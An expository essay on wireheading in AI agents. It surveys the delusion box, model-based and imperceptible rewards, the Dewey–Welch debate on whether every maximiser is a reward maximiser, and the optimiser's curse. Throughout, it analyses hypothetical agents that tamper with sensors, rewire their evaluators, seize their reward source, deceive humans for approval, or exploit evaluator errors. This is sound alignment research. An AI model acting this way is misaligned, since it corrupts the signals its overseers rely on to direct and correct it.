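Everitt and Hutter (2016) give a short general version of the argument in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly about agents that learn their utility function from rewards. They divide each state of the world into an inner state, *i*, and a delusion, *d*. For a chess-playing agent, *i* includes the position on the board, and *d* is what the agent's sensors do to the reward before the agent receives it. Intact sensors pass the reward on unchanged, but sensors the agent has tampered with might report 1 whatever happens.

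Their Theorem 22 assumes that utility depends only on the inner state. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

Σ(*i*, *d*) P(*i*, *d* | *a*) × *u*(*i*) = Σ(*i*) P(*i* | *a*) × *u*(*i*)

The left-hand side sums over every combination of inner state *i* and delusion *d*. Since *u*(*i*) is the same for every *d*, we can sum the probabilities over *d* first, which removes *d* from the formula.

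Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins 60% of the time if it plays properly. Playing is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent spends its time tampering with its sensors instead, it loses the game, so tampering is worth −1 even though the sensors show a win. A reward maximiser would value the same tampering at 1.

The theorem covers a single action and its outcome. Over a longer game, the agent would have another reason not to tamper, because a player that can't see the board will probably play worse. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering that makes no difference to the inner state, since the agent is indifferent to it.

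The assumption about utility does all the work, as Everitt and Hutter show with a counterexample. Let *u*′ be a function that gives the true reward for each state, and define the agent's utility as

*u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*))

This utility function is defined over states of the world, and the agent may understand the world perfectly. But its utility is the reward after the sensors have altered it, so the utility is at its maximum whenever the sensors report 1, whatever happens in the game. The agent tampers with the sensors because their state is the part of the world's state that it values. Defining utility over states instead of observations therefore doesn't prevent tampering unless the designer also picks the right part of the state.

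A designer might only get this approximately right. Everitt and Hutter show that if a delusion can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most ε. So delusion can reverse the agent's choice between two actions only if their values without delusion differ by no more than 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the chess player would still refuse to tamper if, without delusion, playing was worth 0.2 and tampering was worth 0.05.

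To keep ε small, they suggest scoring many small pieces of the agent's representation of the world and adding up the scores. If the sensors take up only a few of the pieces, tampering with them can't add much to the total. This assumes that the designer cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, and that the representation is laid out like the world. It would work better for a designer who wants people to be happy everywhere than for one who wants a particular floor clean.

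Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, although they think a similar argument applies to both. Neither argument covers every kind of wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later treated tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems that need different design principles. The delusion box is a form of input tampering.

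### Finding the temperature in a learned model

Tyler asks how anyone could tell his planet-cooling machine to minimise the temperature itself and not some proxy for it. He thinks that to resist wireheading, a machine has to judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals have to accurately represent the state it is supposed to bring about. He expects the second requirement to cause most of the trouble.

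Hibbard's method has to meet that requirement before the agent has a model. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write both the model and the utility function in advance. Hibbard says that a model-based utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. In the physical world, which lies between these cases, the designer supplies a specification, such as John Smith's name, address and photograph, and the agent searches its learned model for something that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but does not describe them.

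A wrong match could be worse. In the lamp example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", which has to pick out the lamp and not the robot's view of the lamp. As long as the robot never uses the box, the two always agree, and the simplest model might treat them as one variable. The robot can separate them only because it tries the box during training. It switches the box on for a step or two, switches it off, and finds that its earlier view returns, so something other than the view must have kept its state. If the specification had matched the view, the robot's utility would be the one in the first row of the table, and it would keep the box on.

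Thermometers pose the same problem. As long as nobody interferes with them, the temperature and the readings rise and fall together, so a goal that refers to either fits the data equally well. The machine can learn the difference from cases in which the two differ, such as when one thermometer sits in liquid nitrogen while others nearby read 15 degrees and the lake beside them stays unfrozen. A good model will then contain separate variables for the temperature and for each reading, but the designer still has to define the utility function over the right one. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is hard if the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does.

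In a note written the year after his paper, Hibbard accepts that an agent with a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without an accurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

This is a fair answer for gross errors like that one, which would wreck almost any agent's plans, but it's weaker for errors that affect only what the agent values. A commenter on the forum post *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* observed that agents select models that predict sensory inputs correctly, and that such a model can still get utilities wrong. For example, a model that treats the puppy as a moving brown shape might predict the camera image almost as well as one that includes hunger and fear. A robot whose goal is a *happy* puppy needs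 the richer model, but it might not notice that it was using the wrong one, because its predictions would keep coming true.

The agent can also change the thing its utility refers to in a way the designer didn't intend. If a model-based utility function rewards Bob's satisfaction, the agent gains nothing by faking Bob's messages, but it might gain by altering Bob. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) treats a version of this as a separate problem, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. His remedy is a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so that the agent gains nothing by changing people's values to suit the outcome.

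An implementation could also reintroduce wireheading by storing the model in memory that the agent can change. For example, the cleaning agent described by Majha and colleagues overwrites its own belief about the room. Hibbard's examples don't test this because his framework leaves the agent's physical implementation out of the environment.

### Rewards the agent never perceives

The robot in the lamp example can check the lamp at any time by switching off the box. Often an agent can't check the thing it values, or can do so only by giving something up. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by Kosoy, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. Kosoy asks under what conditions an agent could learn to pursue this kind of reward.

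Simply attaching rewards to hidden states doesn't always work. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. Under one hypothesis, A leads to a hidden state worth 1 and B to a hidden state worth 0. Under another, the values are swapped. If the two states produce the same observations, the agent can never learn which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the agent averages 0.5 per step forever, while an agent that knew the truth would earn 1. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world looks the same whether or not it exists.

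Kosoy's solution is to define states by their observable consequences. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future series of observations for every way the agent might act. Situations that agree on all these probabilities count as the same state. An instrumental reward function gives each state a number. The function must be continuous, and the reward for a mixture of states must be the weighted average of their rewards. If a full box of paperclips is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, a box with a 30% chance of being full is worth 0.3. No observation could distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two boxes, so any other number would again depend on something unobservable.

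Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that estimates the reward. The experiment consists of a way of acting that is certain to end and a rule that turns the resulting observations into a number. A single run may give the wrong answer, but the average over many runs equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment of this kind defines an instrumental reward function.

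The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time, and sometimes it shouldn't. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical manipulators and a few destructive mice. The agent controls the manipulators with levers on the outside, and can only guess from the sounds what is happening inside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. It should therefore look occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed, even though it then can't see the paperclips.

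Kosoy also gives an algorithm that alternates between ordinary activity and pauses for the experiment, and proves a limit on its regret, which is how far it falls short of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The proof covers agents that can see which state they are in but may not know what that state is worth, like a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The proof also assumes the agent can't make irreversible mistakes.

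Whether an instrumental reward function prevents delusion depends on the experiment it is based on. If the experiment for the puppy robot is "look through the camera", a photograph over the lens produces the right result, and the function rewards taping it there, just as the function in Everitt and Hutter's counterexample rewards tampering. If the experiment is "remove anything that covers the lens, then look", the photograph doesn't help, because the reward depends on what the robot would find if it checked properly, even if it never does.

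This works only while the robot can still undo the delusion. Suppose the robot glues the photograph on permanently and has no other way of detecting the puppy. The cases with and without a puppy then have the same observable consequences, so they are the same instrumental state and must earn the same reward. The designer could make that reward low, which would discourage the robot from blinding itself, but could not make it depend on whether there is a puppy.

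Kosoy describes a similar limitation for death. If an agent receives one special observation forever after it dies, death is a single state with a fixed reward. A bodyguard robot that might die blocking a bullet then can't account for whether the person it protects survives. Allowing unobservable rewards would solve this, but it would remove the guarantee that the agent can learn. Kosoy considers it more promising to have the agent consult an outside advisor about irreversible actions, though that case remains to be proved.

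Tyler's question also remains open in this setting. A designer will normally describe a reward in terms of one model of the world, which contains things like puppies or temperatures. An instrumental reward function has to cover every possible state, including those that the designer's model can't describe. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension of the reward that agrees with the original description, but leaves the details to future work.

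## The argument that every maximiser is two machines

Hibbard and Kosoy try to prevent wireheading by choosing more carefully what an agent's utility depends on. In April 2011, Curt Welch argued that every machine that computes utility is a reward maximiser underneath. If he is right, their work is largely wasted. Welch was responding to a paper by Daniel Dewey that sharply distinguished two kinds of agent.

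### Dewey's two agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives both agents the same way of predicting the future. In slightly simplified notation, the reward maximiser chooses

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*h*) P(*h* | *a*ₖ) × [ *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ ]

and the observation-utility maximiser chooses

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*h*) P(*h* | *a*ₖ) × *u*(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete history that begins with everything that has happened so far and runs to the last step, *m*. P(*h* | *a*ₖ) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*ₖ now and keeps choosing in the same way.

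The formulas differ only in the last factor. The first agent's rewards are part of *h*, so it has to predict what its rewarder will send. The second agent predicts a history that need not contain rewards and applies *u* to it. The function *u* is part of the formula and stays the same whatever happens in *h*.

In an appendix to the paper, Dewey argues that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser will seize control of its rewarder, as AIXI might with Bob and his button. A reward maximiser may learn that serving people is a good way to earn rewards, but Dewey thinks this stops working once the agent is at least as intelligent as a human. An observation-utility maximiser whose *u* counts paperclips has no motive to seize a rewarder, because it gives a lower score to a future with more reward signals and fewer paperclips.

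This depends on *u*, though. A designer could choose a function that gives its highest score to histories in which the agent rewires itself. Dewey acknowledged in a draft that observation-utility maximisers have no characteristic behaviour as a group, because one can write any agent in that form. The formula removes a motive for wireheading that reward maximisers have whatever their rewards are for, but it doesn't rule out wireheading.

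### Welch's objection

Tyler (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, an online discussion thread that he named after the paper, recommended Dewey's work on 25 April, and Welch answered the same day. Welch agreed with the appendix about reward maximisers. He thought Dewey had failed to notice that it applied to all the other agents in the paper as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who builds a machine that maximises expected value has to include hardware that calculates expected value.
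2. We can regard that hardware as one machine and the rest of the agent as another.
3. The second machine picks actions to maximise the output of the first.
4. A machine that picks actions to maximise a number it gets from another machine is a reward maximiser.
5. So every maximiser that anyone builds is a reward maximiser, and one that is intelligent enough to discover that it can modify the first machine may wirehead.

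Welch said that once someone has built the machine, its hardware is part of the environment too, and the agent can modify it like anything else, whether we call it "agent" or "environment". He had therefore already rejected one reply Dewey might have made, that the evaluator is part of the agent whereas a rewarder is part of the environment.

Tyler thought it made some difference whether the evaluator was inside the agent. If it is, the designer can build in the goal directly, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to work out the goal from the rewards it receives. He conceded that this might not matter much for wireheading. He didn't accept that all such systems would wirehead, but he expected the ones in Dewey's paper to do so unless their designers took special care.

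Welch is right about the labels, since a scoring chip is just as easy to reach with a screwdriver whichever side of the line a diagram puts it on. But this shows only that the agent has an opportunity to tamper, and the fifth step also requires the agent to have a motive.

He also conceded that the two machines might be hard to separate. Some designs could tie the reward value so closely to the rest of the system that an agent would destroy itself before it could benefit from altering the reward. He counted such designs as workarounds, and expected an arms race in which machines could become more intelligent only as long as the workarounds kept up with them. The concession weakens the second premise in practice, but it doesn't remove the supposed motive, because an agent of this kind would still gain by tampering if it could survive doing so.

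Welch had another complaint, which was that Dewey had only renamed the reward function, since the designer has to specify either one. Tyler replied with a small example. An agent has four past experiences:

| Sense data | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | 1 |
| B | E | 3 |
| A | E | 3 |
| B | D | 1 |

The agent receives A again. A reward maximiser would probably choose E, which has earned 3 every time, over D, which has earned 1 every time. An agent with a utility function could choose D, because the designer can make the function favour D regardless of past rewards.

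Welch answered that a designer who wanted D would reward D, and that a good enough learner could eventually be trained to copy any utility function. Tyler thought this was probably right. A designer who controlled the reward function and was allowed to plant false memories of training could get a reward-based learner to produce any finite sequence of actions in response to given sense data.

But two agents can behave identically in every training case and still have different reasons for what they do. A reward maximiser might learn to make paperclips exactly as a paperclip-counting agent would. If both then discover a switch that sends the maximum reward and stops the paperclip machine, only the reward maximiser has a reason to press it. The designer could plant false memories of punishment for pressing that switch, but would then have to foresee every other such switch the agent might find.

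### The same evaluator under two selection rules

Dewey replied to Welch in another online discussion of the paper. He wrote that an observation-utility maximiser evaluates futures with the utility function it has now, rather than trying to bring about futures to which it *will* assign high utility. A very intelligent agent may discover that it can alter this function, but Dewey asked how doing so would lead to a future that scores highly under the current one.

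To see how this affects Welch's argument, we can grant him a machine with a completely separate evaluator. The evaluator is a chip that takes a description of a future and outputs the number of paperclips in that future. The rest of the machine is a model that predicts the result of each action and a selector that chooses an action. The machine can either make 10 paperclips, or make none and rewire the chip to output a million for every description.

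Under Dewey's rule, which we can call the present-score rule, the selector uses the current chip to score each predicted future and picks the one with the highest score. One of these futures contains a rewired chip and no paperclips. The current chip hasn't been rewired, so it counts the paperclips and gives that future a score of 0.

Under the future-output rule, the selector uses the model to predict what number the chip will output after each action, and picks the action with the highest predicted number.

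| Option | Paperclips made | Present score | Predicted future output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the chip | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The present-score machine makes paperclips, and the future-output machine rewires the chip. Both have the same chip, the same model and the same two options. We could unplug the chip from either machine. A separable evaluator therefore isn't enough to make a machine wirehead.

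The result holds even if the tampering rarely works. If the rewiring worked only once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise left the machine with no paperclips and an output of 0, the expected future output from attempting it would still be 1,000. The future-output machine would choose to make paperclips only if the rewiring worked less than once in 100,000 attempts. The present-score machine gives the attempt a score of 0 however likely it is to succeed.

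The present-score machine, however, places no value on keeping its chip unchanged. Making 10 paperclips and then rewiring the chip at no cost would also score 10, so the machine would be indifferent between doing that and leaving the chip alone. If it had further decisions to make, the rewired chip would guide those too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later covered this case with a theorem about agents that evaluate the future with their current utility functions.

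So Welch's third premise has two meanings. "Picks actions to maximise the output of the first machine" is true of Dewey's agent if it means that the selector picks the option that the evaluator now scores highest. The fourth premise depends on it meaning that the selector tries to make the evaluator produce a high number later. An agent can do the first without doing the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

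This also explains why the evaluator's location matters so little. We could put the chip in a box across the room and connect it to the selector by a long wire. The machine would have no motive to open the box as long as the selector sent the chip descriptions of futures and compared its answers. If we instead buried the chip deep inside the machine and had the selector maximise the chip's predicted output, the machine would have a motive to dig it out.

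One of Welch's own examples follows the present-score rule. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, uses a neural network to estimate the probability of winning from any position. The network learned from a huge number of games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. To choose a move, the program compares the network's current estimates for the positions it can reach. It doesn't look for moves that would change the network so that its estimates rise. This is a weak test, since the program can only make legal backgammon moves and none of them alters the network. But it shows that a machine with a distinct evaluator, trained on rewards, need not select actions the way Welch's argument requires.

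### An earlier disagreement about reward-seeking

Tyler and Welch had argued about a similar point two years earlier. Tyler (2009), in *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who described reward-seeking as planning for a future that, "in the future, you will consider to be good". This is close to the future-output rule. Tyler accepted that systems of this kind would wirehead, but he did not accept that every system that learns from rewards is of this kind. He suggested that if the rewards match the intended goal closely enough during learning, the system might conclude that its goal is the intended outcome in the world and not the reward. He regarded human brains as reinforcement-learning systems and pointed out that not all humans wirehead.

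Welch thought humans merely lack the means and the knowledge to wirehead themselves. Drugs give a temporary and inferior version of wireheading, nobody can easily perform brain surgery on themselves, and most people don't know how their brains produce rewards. He expected any smart AI that understood what it was to tamper with its reward if it could.

But understanding the mechanism isn't enough to create the motive. Tyler observes that many people would never willingly become heroin addicts, but that a year of forced injections would leave them desperate for the next dose. Someone can predict that she would value heroin very highly after that year and still refuse the first dose, because she judges the year by what she wants now. The example counts against the idea that an agent must adopt the future-output rule as soon as it understands itself, though it doesn't show which rule an artificial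 learner would end up with.

Tyler suggested building a machine that is certain, with probability 1, that its purpose is to collect gold. No evidence could then persuade it that its purpose was pleasure. But this belief protects the machine only if the selector uses it. A future-output machine could be certain that it was built to collect gold and still rewire its chip, because it predicts that doing so would produce the highest output.

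### Hibbard's reward at the last step

Bill Hibbard raised a more mathematical version of the objection in the 2011 debate. In Dewey's draft, the designer assigns a utility *U*(*w*) to each outcome *w*, and the agent averages over the outcomes that a history might have led to. Hibbard set the reward to zero at every step before the last, and made the last reward equal to this average:

*r*ₘ = Σ(*w*) *U*(*w*) × P(*w* | *h*)

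The right-hand side is the expected utility of the history, or *u*(*h*) in the second formula. The rewards then also sum to *u*(*h*), so the reward maximiser makes the same choices as the observation-utility maximiser. Hibbard asked whether Dewey's argument about reward maximisers applies to both agents if they are identical.

Dewey answered that rewards are part of the agent's observations and come from the environment. One can't mathematically define a reward to equal something and then call the result a reward maximiser.

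For the paperclip machine, let *u*(*h*) be the number of paperclips at the end. If the last reward equals *u*(*h*) by definition, it is 10 when the machine makes paperclips and 0 when it doesn't, whatever any chip outputs. Hibbard's algebra is correct, but the agent has no rewarder to seize. If instead a chip calculates *u*(*h*) and sends the answer to the agent as a percept, the agent is a reward maximiser, but the reward equals *u*(*h*) only in futures where the chip works properly. If the agent rewires the chip, *u*(*h*) is 0 and the reward is a million.

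Hibbard's construction shows that a sum of rewards can represent any utility function over complete histories, so we can't tell from the algebra alone whether an agent will seize its rewarder. Dewey's answer shows that reward maximisers and utility maximisers behave differently when the reward is a physical signal that the agent can influence. But an engineer who tries to build Dewey's agent could still end up with a reward maximiser, by putting the utility calculation on a chip and connecting the chip to the reward input of a standard reinforcement-learning program. Welch's warning would apply to that agent.

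### Demski's version

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* restates the distinction while comparing three kinds of agent. Standard reinforcement-learning agents, including AIXI, have a reason to hack whatever supplies their reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Observation-utility agents solve it by assessing plans with their current utility subsystem instead of predicting its future output.

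An earlier post in the series compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the word to talk about the city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. An observation-utility agent uses the function in its utility module to judge futures. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise "the function in the utility module", whatever that function is. If this agent replaces the function with one that always returns a million, that description now refers to the new function.

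The alternative to changing the rule is to punish tampering. Welch suggested in 2009 that designers could fit strong pain sensors to the parts they didn't want a robot to touch, but he recognised that a robot that understood its own construction could build another machine to perform the operation, strap itself down and press "go". *Stable Pointers to Value II* makes the general point that the designers would need to know in advance everything they had to punish, while the agent kept getting smarter and its reward circuit stayed the same. An observation-utility agent doesn't need these punishments because it has no motive to interfere with its utility subsystem.

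Demski's hard problem arises when nobody can write down the right function. An agent meant to satisfy a human needs some definition of how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. If it refers to the human's stated approval, for example, the agent may be able to obtain that approval by deception. The present-score rule does not help, because the agent's current function already gives deception a high score.

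The third kind of agent in Demski's comparison, the approval-directed agent, picks each action by how much a human would approve of it, instead of planning to maximise total approval over time. An agent that plans ahead might spend a week making the human easier to please. An approval-directed agent gets no credit for increasing later approval, so it would start doing this only if the human would approve of the first step. However, it needs a trustworthy model of human judgement and has to compete with systems that plan ahead.

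### Counterfeit inputs

Welch was wrong to infer that every maximiser has the reward maximiser's motive, but an agent that follows the present-score rule can still go wrong in some of the ways he feared. The most direct way is by tampering with its inputs, as with the delusion box. If the paperclip chip scores predicted camera images, the machine will prefer a photograph of 1,000 paperclips to 10 real ones, even though it has no motive to change the chip.

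*Stable Pointers to Value II* extends the problem to a system that learns from examples what bridge-building is. If the system learns to classify camera images, it can get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The trainers can't cover every such trick with negative examples.

A classifier that follows Hibbard in taking its input from the system's model of the world would reject the video. But another concept, "situations that the trainers labelled as bridge-building", now fits the training data just as well, and it even covers the trainers' mistakes. No further negative example can rule it out, because the trainers would have to label that example as both positive and negative.

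Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is labelling anything. Unlike the unwanted concept, the intended one covers that bridge. This requires the system to describe the contents of its model in terms people can understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

### Physical faults

Welch's point that the evaluator is physical hardware also holds. A present-score machine has no incentive to rewire its chip, but a power surge could still damage it. If a surge leaves the chip outputting a million for the plan "do nothing", the selector will pick that plan, because the fault has changed the present score. A careless technician or a hostile outsider could cause the same fault.

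The machine could also damage the chip by accident. Its model might leave out the machine's hardware, as AIXI's does, and treat the chip as ordinary metal. A plan to melt the chip down for an eleventh paperclip would then score 11, and the machine would destroy its evaluator without intending to raise the evaluator's output. A better model would prevent this particular accident by predicting that the machine is likely to make fewer paperclips without a working evaluator.

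### Plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes

A plan can also score well because the current evaluator is wrong about it. Suppose the paperclip chip is accurate for nearly every plan, but one plan in a million, with no pattern to the errors, gets a score of a million paperclips when it would make none. A machine that considers ten random plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A machine that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. If no correctly scored plan makes a million paperclips, the second machine will choose a plan that makes none, so it does worse than the first despite searching more thoroughly.

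This is an extreme case of the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and considering more options selects more strongly for errors.

A parable published online in 2022 applies this to agents that aim to find plans an evaluator rates highly. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing so, or about plans that she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first the two versions of the boy act alike.

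The boy who cares about evaluations consults a mental model of his mother. As he gets smarter, he finds that the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the gym teacher his mother has a crush on. He works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. Eventually he becomes superintelligent and finds that if he draws certain strange symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9.

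The boy has not altered his mother or his model of her. He scores every plan with his current evaluator, so he follows the present-score rule, but the rule does not stop him.

Whether he has made a mistake depends on what he values. If his utility function is the rating itself, he has maximised it correctly, and his mother gave him the wrong goal, as happened with the program that skidded in circles instead of winning the boat race. But if the rating is only his estimate of something else he values, such as how much he will learn, he has fooled himself and will be worse off by his own standards. An ideal agent can't make this mistake because it calculates its utility function exactly, but a machine that has to estimate utility can.

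The essay that contains the parable considers and rejects several repairs. One is to make the evaluator smarter as the planner gets smarter, because checking a plan is supposed to be easier than inventing one. But this advantage may disappear if the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to mislead it. Another is to accept any plan that scores above a threshold, which could still let in plans with terrible side effects. A third is to cap the score, which doesn't help if bad plans can also reach the cap.

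A statistical correction can discount implausibly high estimates, but it needs accurate assumptions about the errors. If the paperclip machine assumed that its chip was never wrong by more than 20, it would read a report of a million as at least 999,980 paperclips. A wide search will tend to find the cases where such assumptions fail.

In a follow-up essay, the same author was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. These are personal judgements, and they concern planners that search for whatever the evaluator rates highest, which the author proposes to avoid building. An agent that cares about diamonds could predict that searching through deceptive plans would lead to fewer diamonds, and decide not to search there. It would still evaluate plans, but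 without searching for the one with the highest possible evaluation.

A reader objected that the boy who really values hard work could be fooled too. He might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would cure his distractions, and ask a friend to operate. The author agreed that he could make such a mistake, but replied that he wouldn't seek out mistakes. Not seeking them out helps when the agent can tell in advance which plans are likely to mislead it. It gives less protection against errors like those of the paperclip chip, which have no pattern. The agent can reduce the risk of those errors only by considering fewer plans or by checking the winning plan independently.

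The number of options also affects Demski's approval-directed agents. If an agent has four possible moves, a human or a model of one judges only four options at each step. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible plans of ten moves, so judging single moves instead of whole plans gives the agent far fewer chances to find an option the evaluator misjudges. This advantage shrinks quickly as actions become more complicated. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, there are vastly more than a million possible actions, and some may persuade the evaluator to approve of almost anything.

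## An agent with no part that computes value

Welch's first premise was that anyone who builds a maximising machine must include hardware that calculates expected value. A lookup table is a counterexample. It lists every history the agent could encounter, with one action beside each. The agent finds its current history in the list and takes the action beside it.

### Building the table

Suppose a cleaning robot has two steps left. The floor is either clean or dirty, and at each step the robot sweeps or waits. The robot earns a reward of 10 if the floor is clean at the end of a step and nothing if it is dirty. Sweeping uses battery charge, which reduces the reward by 4. Sweeping a dirty floor cleans it half the time, and sweeping a clean floor keeps it clean. If the robot waits, a dirty floor stays dirty, and a clean floor has a 70% chance of staying clean.

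The designer works backwards from the last step. On a clean floor, sweeping is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot should wait. On a dirty floor, sweeping is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 and waiting is worth 0, so it should sweep. Starting the last step with a clean floor is therefore worth 7, and starting it with a dirty floor is worth 1. The designer can now add these figures to the results of the first step. For a floor that starts clean:

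Value of sweeping first = 10 − 4 + 7 = 13

Value of waiting first = 0.7 × (10 + 7) + 0.3 × (0 + 1) = 12.2

The same method gives the other values.

| Step | Floor | Value of sweeping | Value of waiting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dirty | 5 | 1 | Sweep |
| First | Clean | 13 | 12.2 | Sweep |
| Second | Dirty | 1 | 0 | Sweep |
| Second | Clean | 6 | 7 | Wait |

The designer copies the table into the robot without the two columns of values, then discards the calculation. A complete table of histories would have ten rows: two for the possible floors at the first step, and eight for the combinations of first floor, first action and second floor at the second step. Four rows are enough here because the best action on the second step depends only on the current floor.

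On average the robot earns 13 from a clean floor and 5 from a dirty one, and no machine can do better in this problem. It is an optimal agent under the standard definition, which depends only on what an agent does. But no part of it computes or stores how good anything is. We can't recover the designer's numbers from the table, because any penalty for sweeping between 3 and 5 produces the same four actions.

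Creating this robot did require an evaluator, the designer's calculation, but Welch's argument requires one that the running machine could tamper with.

Without an evaluator, the robot can't adjust its choices when circumstances change. If a better battery cuts the penalty for sweeping to 2, sweeping a clean floor on the last step is worth 8 and waiting is still worth 7. A robot that plans with the new penalty would sweep, but the table robot would keep waiting until somebody compiled a new table.

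### What the representation theorems prove

Two famous theorems can seem to put utilities back inside every consistent agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the first in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of a clean floor and a 40% chance of a dirty one, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
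- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the lottery is the same.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

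Suppose an agent prefers a clean floor to a stained one and a stained floor to a dirty one. We can set the utility of a clean floor at 1 and of a dirty floor at 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between a stained floor and some lottery between a clean floor and a dirty one. If that lottery has a 60% chance of a clean floor, the stained floor has utility 0.6. We worked out this number from the agent's preferences, and the agent need not store it anywhere.

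Leonard Savage's theorem doesn't assume that probabilities are given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, whereas Savage treated them as degrees of belief. His agent ranks acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. The ranking must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states may affect which act the agent prefers. The agent must rank outcomes the same way in every state, and which of two events it would rather bet on can't depend on the prize. The remaining axioms require that the agent have at least one strict preference, and that the states divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in a very improbable one never reverses a strict preference. If the set of outcomes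 is infinite, the theorem needs one more axiom.

Savage derives a utility function and a unique probability function from such a ranking, but *Realism and representations in decision theory* notes that he needs infinitely many states.

Both theorems start with an agent's preferences and derive a description of them. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, the agent evaluates acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility". Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it a human teller.

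Their other example is a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires. His preferences stay as they were, so he still acts to keep Irene Adler safe, although he now wants to endanger her. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

The four-row table doesn't contain enough preferences for either theorem to apply. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, observe that Savage's theorem needs a ranking of all the available actions, while a policy specifies only the preferred one. But we can imagine an infinite table that lists a choice for every pair of lotteries. If those choices satisfy the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a utility function represents them, even though the machine still only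 looks up answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* answers this sort of objection by suggesting that if someone's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern, the best explanation may be that she really has the corresponding beliefs and desires. This is a reasonable inference about a person, whose reasoning we can't inspect. But we already know that a designer calculated the table robot's utilities and wrote down the results, and this explains its preferences better.

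### Dewey's construction

The representation theorems at least exclude agents with inconsistent preferences. Dewey's draft contained a construction that excludes no agent at all. Let A be any agent whose action depends only on its history, and define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

Suppose A is a broken cleaning robot that always waits. A maximiser of this *u* is certain to get 1 if it waits at every step, and gets 0 if it ever sweeps. So it waits forever, even if the floor is dirty. The probabilities don't affect the result, so the maximiser doesn't need any beliefs about the floor.

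In this construction, once a history contains even one action that A wouldn't have taken, every continuation scores 0, so the maximiser has no reason to go back to copying A. The version by Everitt, Filan and colleagues avoids this small gap by scoring only the latest action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same device to study a harder problem. They want to infer what a person values from what she does, without assuming that she is good at getting it. So they split her policy into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions. At least three trivial splits fit every policy:

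- The reward is 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it and follows the policy anyway.
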